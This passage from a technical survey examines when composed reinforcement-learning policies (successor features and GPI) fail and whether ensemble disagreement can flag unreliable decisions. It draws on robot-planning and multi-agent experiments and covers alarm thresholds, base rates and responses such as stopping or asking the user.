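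Each stored value is correct for the teammates it describes, so an ensemble trained on the library's data could agree perfectly on 134 for agent 1, although agent 1 now earns only 93. The paper's abstract claims that the team can do worse than every policy in the library, but the proof shows only that it can do worse than the best one, and the other entry in the example is worth 213.

A team can avoid this loss by switching to the same library entry together. Zhao and Li prove that the result is then never worse than the best entry, if the stored values are correct. But the team can only use combinations of behaviour that it has trained together, which is a problem when agents have different goals. Independent choices are safe under stricter conditions, including that no agent affects another's movements or rewards.

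In an experiment with two agents on a 5 × 5 grid, the researchers varied the probability of a collision when both agents headed for the same cell. They also trained a composer, a network that selects library entries for the agents based on the state of the whole team. The average team returns, when both agents needed the same area, were:

| Collision probability | Team switches together | Agents choose independently | Learned composer |
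|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 |
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 31.5 |
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 31.2 | 7.1 | 31.2 |

Independent choices were the best option without collisions and by far the worst when collisions were certain. The features could not express the collision penalty, so the stored values would have missed it even if they had been up to date. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the failure came from outdated values and how much from the features.

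### Changed dynamics

A single robot has the same problem if its surroundings change. Suppose it is five steps from the coffee drop-off and γ = 0.9, so the delivery is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66. If a wet floor halves the robot's speed, it arrives after ten steps and the delivery is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.39, but every network trained on the dry floor still predicts 0.66. The upper and lower bounds don't help either, because they also come from stored values and still coincide at 8 on the coffee task.

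The bound by Nikulski and colleagues shows how much a change in dynamics could cost. Let κ measure the change as the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of the next state, taking the worst state and action. If all the library's dynamics differ from the new ones by the same κ, and one component was trained for the new reward, the bound with exact estimates becomes

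loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) · φ_max · ‖w‖ · κ · ( 1/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ)² )

The first term in the brackets accounts for following a policy designed for different dynamics. The second is there because the method's predictions follow the new dynamics only for the first step.

This bound is too loose to serve as an alarm. With γ = 0.9 and both φ_max and the length of w equal to 1, the bound on the loss is 2,000 · κ. If the wet floor changes where the robot ends up in 1% of cases, κ is 0.02 and the bound is 40, although no policy can earn more than 10 in total. The bound drops below 10 only if the change affects fewer than one case in 400.

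The grid-world experiments of Nikulski and colleagues show how training in several environments can hide the problem. An agent moved in the intended direction with a probability of either 65% or 95%, depending on the training environment. A standard successor-feature network, with no input for the dynamics, made its smallest errors when this probability was slightly below the average of 80%. Its average value error across all the test environments was 0.131, and its policy matched the optimal action in 86.7% of states. The full robust method, trained on the same environments, had an error of 0.063 and matched the optimal action in 93.6%. Several standard networks trained on the same mixture would probably learn similar averages, and so agree on values that fit neither training environment.

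The robust method does not detect a change by itself, because the researchers gave it the true dynamics in these tests. A system can look for changes by averaging the signed one-step error from the previous section's recalibration, φ + γ · ψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a), over new steps. If ψ is correct and the environment has not changed, the average is zero. When the wet floor keeps the robot in place five steps from the drop-off, the coffee entry of the error is 0.9 × 0.66 − 0.66 = −0.07. This entry is zero whenever the robot advances normally, so its average becomes negative long before the robot has finished enough runs to compare returns. In the team example, the same check gives agent 1 an error of −41 after the first action, because it has earned 33 and can expect 60 more but had predicted 134.

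Estimation errors can also move this average away from zero, so engineers should compare it with the average on held-back steps from the original environment. The check covers only the states that the robot visits, so it cannot detect a wet corridor before the robot enters it.

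## Using disagreement to reject tasks, filter skills or hand over control

Disagreement among value estimates may improve decisions where the problem is a lack of data, though it cannot reveal a missing feature or a wet floor. A few experiments have used it to decide which tasks an agent should decline, which skills a robot should leave out of a plan and which expert a learner should consult.

### Rejecting tasks at the start

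Zanger and colleagues tested their pair of networks, which approximates the variance of an ensemble, on an agent that can reject tasks. The agent moves through a grid with four doors of different colours in random places and must open the door of a given colour. Each success earns a reward and moves the agent to a random new position, so it can collect many rewards in a fixed-length episode. The agent learns only from recordings of another policy, which was an expert at most combinations of task and layout but failed systematically at others, for example whenever the door was in the north wall.

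To do better at those doors, the agent has to depart from the recorded behaviour. The data do not cover such departures, so its value estimates for those tasks are guesses. At the start of an episode, the agent finds its preferred first action for each colour and rejects the colours whose estimates are most uncertain, up to a set number. The experimenters then assign one of the remaining colours and measure the return.

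| How the agent rejects tasks | Grid size 5 | Grid size 8 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| Pair of networks | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with an uncertainty prior | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |

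On the largest grid, the pair of networks did about twice as well as random rejection. The ensemble of 35 did slightly worse than the pair, but their 90% confidence intervals overlapped. Enlarging the ensemble from 3 to 15 members helped much more than enlarging it from 15 to 35, which fits the earlier calculation that a variance estimated from three networks is extremely noisy.

Plain random network distillation, which only measures how unfamiliar an input is, did worse than rejecting tasks at random. Suppose an agent must reject one of four doors, and earns 10 at three of them and nothing at the fourth. Random rejection gives an average of 7.5, perfect rejection gives 10, and always rejecting a good door gives 6.7. An uninformative signal would match random rejection, so this one must have tended to reject tasks the agent did well on. Zanger and colleagues point out that most combinations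 of task and layout occur in the data, including those the recorded policy failed at, so unfamiliarity at the start isn't enough to identify the bad ones. They don't explain why the signal did worse than chance. One possibility is that a failing policy spends the whole episode in the same few positions, which makes those tasks look familiar.

The comparison between random rejection and the ensembles may mix two effects, since averaging an ensemble's values can also lead to better actions. The pair of networks only measures uncertainty, so its advantage over random rejection is probably a cleaner estimate of how much rejection helps. The returns come from the best policy found during training, which a user could not identify without testing. Because the agent always rejects a set number of colours, the experiment tests how well the signal ranks a few tasks in one layout, but not whether a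 fixed threshold would work across layouts.

The main limitation for a policy library is that the agent has a single network that takes the task as an input, with no separate components, no task vectors that a user can set freely and no GPI rule. The agent also decides only once, in the initial state. Its uncertainty there reflects gaps in the data that it would meet later, but in a GPI system a check at the start would cover only the states on each component's own path, and could miss states that the robot reaches by switching between components.

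### Leaving doubtful skills out of a plan

Robots with a library of skills face a related problem, although they usually combine the skills one after another. Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues (2022), in *STAP*, trained four skills separately: picking up an object, placing it, pulling it with a hook and pushing it with a hook. Each skill is a single decision, such as where to grasp the hook, and earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its Q-value is therefore its probability of success, and the chance that a whole plan succeeds is roughly the product

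Q₁ · Q₂ · … · Q_H

where H is the number of skills in the plan and a learned model predicts the state in which each skill will start. Ten skills with a value of 0.9 each give 0.35. The planner searches through many ways of carrying out the same sequence and executes the one with the highest product.

An early skill can leave the objects in a position that the next skill has never encountered. Suppose one plan has two skills with reliable values of 0.8, for a product of 0.64. In another plan, the first skill has a value of 0.9 and the second has an estimated value of 0.95, but the second skill is certain to fail from its unfamiliar starting position. The planner chooses this plan because its estimated product is higher, at 0.86. The same selection effect occurs in GPI, and it has many chances to occur when a planner compares thousands of candidates.

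Agia and colleagues dealt with this by adding an uncertainty estimate to each Q-function and discarding the most uncertain plans. Their method, SCOD, uses each skill's training data to put a normal distribution around the output of the already trained network. SCOD needs no ensemble and no change to the training, but it slows planning down. Their work therefore tests filtering by uncertainty rather than by disagreement, although they suggest ensembles as a faster alternative in the appendix.

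They compared the same planner with and without the filter on two problems. In the first, the robot had to fetch a block that might be out of reach. The planner succeeded in 97% of cases without the filter and did slightly worse with it. In the second, the robot had to pack several objects of its choice onto a rack. Some of the available objects were stacked, tipped over or behind the robot's base, which never happened in training. The filter helped a great deal here, because without it the planner sometimes relied on values for objects that the skills could not handle.

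The planner discarded a fixed number of plans, which may explain the small loss on the first problem. With a fixed number, it discards plans even when all of them are sound and still executes one when all of them are unsound. A disagreement threshold avoids both problems, provided that a sensible value can be found.

In *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023), a language model proposes skills for an instruction such as "get two boxes onto the rack", and a planner checks whether the robot can carry them out. The language model sometimes proposes nonsense, such as picking up the table. Training did not cover such failures, and some of the Q-values for these proposals were wrongly high. Each skill therefore has eight Q-networks, and the system rejects a proposal if the variance of their outputs reaches a threshold set for that skill.

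To set the thresholds, the researchers generated 100,000 impossible combinations of states and actions for each skill. This took less than an hour on one processor because they already knew that all of these attempts would fail. The variance was about ten times as large on these combinations as on the training data, so they chose thresholds in between: 0.12 for placing, 0.10 for picking and pulling, and 0.06 for pushing. For example, if seven of the eight networks predict certain failure and one predicts certain success, the variance is 1/8 × 7/8 ≈ 0.11, which is enough to reject a pick but not a place. If all eight predict certain success, the variance is zero and the proposal passes, even if it is impossible.

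The thresholds also depend on the examples used to set them. Picking up a table is an obvious mistake, but a valid skill applied to a box at an unusual angle may produce a variance between those of the two groups. The tipped and stacked objects in the packing experiment are closer to this harder case.

Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of attempts on a set of table-top tasks, against 13% for earlier planners based on language models. This difference is little evidence that the filter helps, since Lin and colleagues gave the same filter to every method they compared. They attribute the gain mainly to checking whole sequences of skills instead of one skill at a time.

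### Watching the robot while it runs

Both planners can reject a plan before the robot moves. More recent work also checks for signs of failure during execution. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines the two planners with monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour and lack of progress on the task, without needing examples of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) treats failure detection as a yes-or-no decision that the system repeats during the run, based on everything the robot has observed and done so far.

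These monitors are for policies that imitate demonstrations. Such policies often have no Q-values, so the monitors have to use other signals. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines several unfamiliar observations in a row with high uncertainty about the next actions. It detects unfamiliar observations with random network distillation. That method did very badly at rejecting doors because the doors were mostly familiar and only the behaviour they required was new, but an unfamiliar scene can be a useful warning during a run.

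For the second signal, the method measures the entropy of the proposed actions rather than their variance. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that has learned both routes proposes actions that lie far apart, so their variance is high even without real uncertainty. This is the same false alarm that two equally good corridors cause, but within a single policy.

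### Choosing among experts

In the experiments so far, high uncertainty was a reason to avoid something. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, use it as a reason to try something. A learner has access to several imperfect expert policies, none of which is best in every state, and has to find out which one to imitate where. For each expert, an ensemble of networks estimates the value of following it, and the learner consults the expert with the highest

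average value + standard deviation

The expert then takes over for the rest of the episode, and the result improves the estimate of that expert's value. Suppose one expert has an estimated value of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has an estimated value of 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Adding the standard deviation to the value gives 6.5 and 7, so the learner consults the second expert, which might be better. A deployed robot that must avoid a bad run would instead subtract the standard deviation, which gives 5.5 and 3, and follow the first expert.

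Liu and colleagues also derived how many visits to a state the learner needs to identify the best expert there. The number grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the best expert's value and another expert's, so halving Δ roughly quadruples the visits needed for that expert. A large difference between policies therefore makes the choice easier, which is another reason not to read between-policy spread as a warning. When the difference is small, the learner is more likely to choose the wrong expert but loses less value by doing so.

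On three of four simulated control tasks, each with three experts, the method did better than an earlier one that consults experts at random. On the "cheetah" task, it soon consulted the good expert most often, while the earlier method kept consulting the good, mediocre and bad experts almost equally often.

A second version also decides when to hand over. The learner acts on its own until it reaches a state where the uncertainty about the most promising expert's value exceeds a threshold, and then that expert takes control. The learner never hands over if the threshold is too high, so its estimates stay poor, and it hands over immediately if the threshold is too low, which wastes time on states it already knows. This version did better still on the cheetah task, but Liu and colleagues warn that it depends on the environment and needs careful tuning. Their theoretical threshold depends on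 the differences between the experts' true values, which nobody knows in advance.

The handover gives control to an expert because the expert's value is uncertain and new data help most there, whereas a safety measure would do the opposite. The experiments therefore support using ensemble disagreement to guide learning, but they don't show that handing over control prevents failures.

### The missing experiment on GPI

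None of these studies tests a GPI policy. A search of preprints from June 2024 onwards found no study that measures whether between-policy spread or the GPI gap predicts when such a policy fails. The closest match, Zhao and Li's work on teams of agents, examines when composition is safe but does not use disagreement as a predictor.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run in simulation. Researchers could take a fixed library, run the composed policy on a few hundred new task vectors, and record the spread, the gap and the within-policy disagreement at each decision. They would also need to define failure. If it means earning less than the estimates predicted, the robot in the meeting does not fail, because its estimates correctly predict a bad result. If it means earning less than the best possible policy, the robot falls short by 6, and the researchers have to train a new agent on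 every test task to find out what was possible. Within-policy disagreement could plausibly predict the first kind of failure, but there is little reason to expect it to predict the second.

Tests of these signals should also compare them with simpler predictors, such as the highest component value or the distance to the nearest training task. Each test should be repeated with several libraries, since the spread depends on which components a library contains.

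### Rejection curves

A common way to evaluate an alarm is to rank all test cases by its signal, reject the most suspicious fraction and measure how well the system does on the rest. Plotting that performance against the fraction rejected gives a rejection curve. The door experiment is similar but gives only one point on such a curve.

Suppose a composed policy earns 10 on eight tasks and 0 on two others. When tasks are ranked from most to least suspect, a good disagreement signal puts the two failed tasks first and fourth, while a misleading one puts them last.

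| Tasks rejected | Perfect signal | Good signal | Random | Misleading signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 of 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 2 of 10 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 4 of 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

The good signal looks perfect with one rejected task but much weaker with two, so a result at a single rejection count can make a signal look better or worse than it is.

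Average return is also a doubtful measure when the best achievable return differs between tasks. If the best possible policy gets a return of 3 on one task and 10 on the others, rejecting the first raises the average even if the robot does it perfectly. A signal that only picks out tasks with low achievable returns would therefore produce a good curve without detecting any failures. Plotting the shortfall from the best achievable return avoids this problem but requires knowing that return.

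The curve also doesn't include any loss to the user from rejected tasks. If there is such a loss, the robot should stop rejecting tasks once attempting the next one is better than declining it.

### Base rates and repeated decisions

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unreliable states are rare. Suppose that 2% of states are unreliable, and that a detector flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of the reliable ones. Out of 10,000 states, it flags 180 of the 200 unreliable ones and 980 of the 9,800 reliable ones. Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged states, or about 16%, are actually unreliable.

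The same detector looks much better where failures are common:

| Share of unreliable states | Correct alarms, with 10% false alarms | Correct alarms, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

An experiment that mixes failures and successes in equal numbers will therefore overstate how often an alarm is right in ordinary use. Failures were probably common in the door experiment, since random rejection earned only about half as much as the best method. The result shows that the signal ranks tasks usefully, but it doesn't show how often an alarm would be right for a robot that rarely fails.

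In the first example, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. Only 20 of the 8,840 states without an alarm are unreliable, or about 0.2%, compared with 2% of all states.

Checking at every step makes a false alarm more likely during a run. If a run has 50 decisions and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of faultless runs will contain at least one. At 10%, nearly all of them will. In practice, neighbouring states tend to set off the alarm together, which lowers these figures by an amount that engineers would have to measure.

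Setting the threshold for whole runs is simpler. Engineers record the highest disagreement in each of 19 successful runs and use the largest of these values as the threshold. By the standard conformal guarantee, a new successful run that is exchangeable with those 19 has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This limits false alarms but does not limit how many failures the alarm will miss, because the threshold is set without data from failed runs.

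### One threshold or several

Text2Motion sets a separate threshold for each skill, and the one for pushing is half the one for placing. A policy library could also set a threshold for each component, using recorded runs of that component. Setting a threshold for each task is harder because a new task has no runs to calibrate on. Rescaling by the length of the task vector only partly makes up for that.

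A threshold on disagreement alone also doesn't account for how much value a mistake would lose. Suppose the best two actions differ in value by 2 in one state and by 0.5 in another, and all the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The robot picks the worse action 8% of the time in the first state and 36% of the time in the second. Multiplying these rates by the differences in value gives similar expected losses of 0.16 and 0.18. An alarm based on the chance of a wrong choice would still go off mainly in the second state, where each mistake loses less.

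If the engineers can put a price on failures and responses, they can choose a threshold directly. An alarm is worth acting on if the chance that it is correct, multiplied by the loss the response would prevent, exceeds the cost of the response. Whether the 16% chance is high enough therefore depends on the response.

### Asking, following one component or stopping

In the example with 180 correct and 980 false alarms, assume that each response fully prevents the failure when the alarm is correct. Stopping in the middle of the office robot's mixed task loses a return of 4.5 for each false alarm, or 4,410 in total, so stopping is worthwhile only if preventing a failure raises the return by at least 24.5. This break-even point is 2.7 if the robot instead follows a single component whose return is 0.5 lower than the composed policy's. It is 3.2 if the robot asks the user a question that lowers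 the return by 0.5 whether or not the alarm is correct.

Whether a response prevents the failure depends on the failure's cause. Asking the user helps if the uncertainty is about the task vector, because the user knows whether coffee matters more than mail. The user is unlikely to know how many coffees π1 will deliver, so asking whether the robot should trust an uncertain successor feature achieves little. A useful question is about outcomes, such as whether the user prefers eight coffees and one letter or four of each. The robot must also be able to wait safely for an answer.

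Following one component avoids states that only switching can reach, and that component may already have a record of successful runs. The choice of component should not rest on the suspicious estimate alone, so the robot could pick the one with the highest value after subtracting its disagreement. This response gives up any gains from composition, and it doesn't help if the whole library is unsuitable, as in the meeting. It can also come too late, because a robot that switches back to its coffee policy with a tray full of mail may be in a state that policy never encountered.

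In the meeting, stopping would be the best response because it earns 0. On the coffee task, a false alarm would lose the full 8. Stopping is least disruptive before the robot has started, which is when the door-opening agent and the two skill planners make their decisions. Stopping partway through a task may be disruptive and unsafe, so the robot needs a tested way to stop, such as putting down the tray first.

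A good time to check a composed policy for disagreement is just before it switches components. If the new component's estimates disagree too much, the robot can keep following its current component, without having to stop or find its way back.
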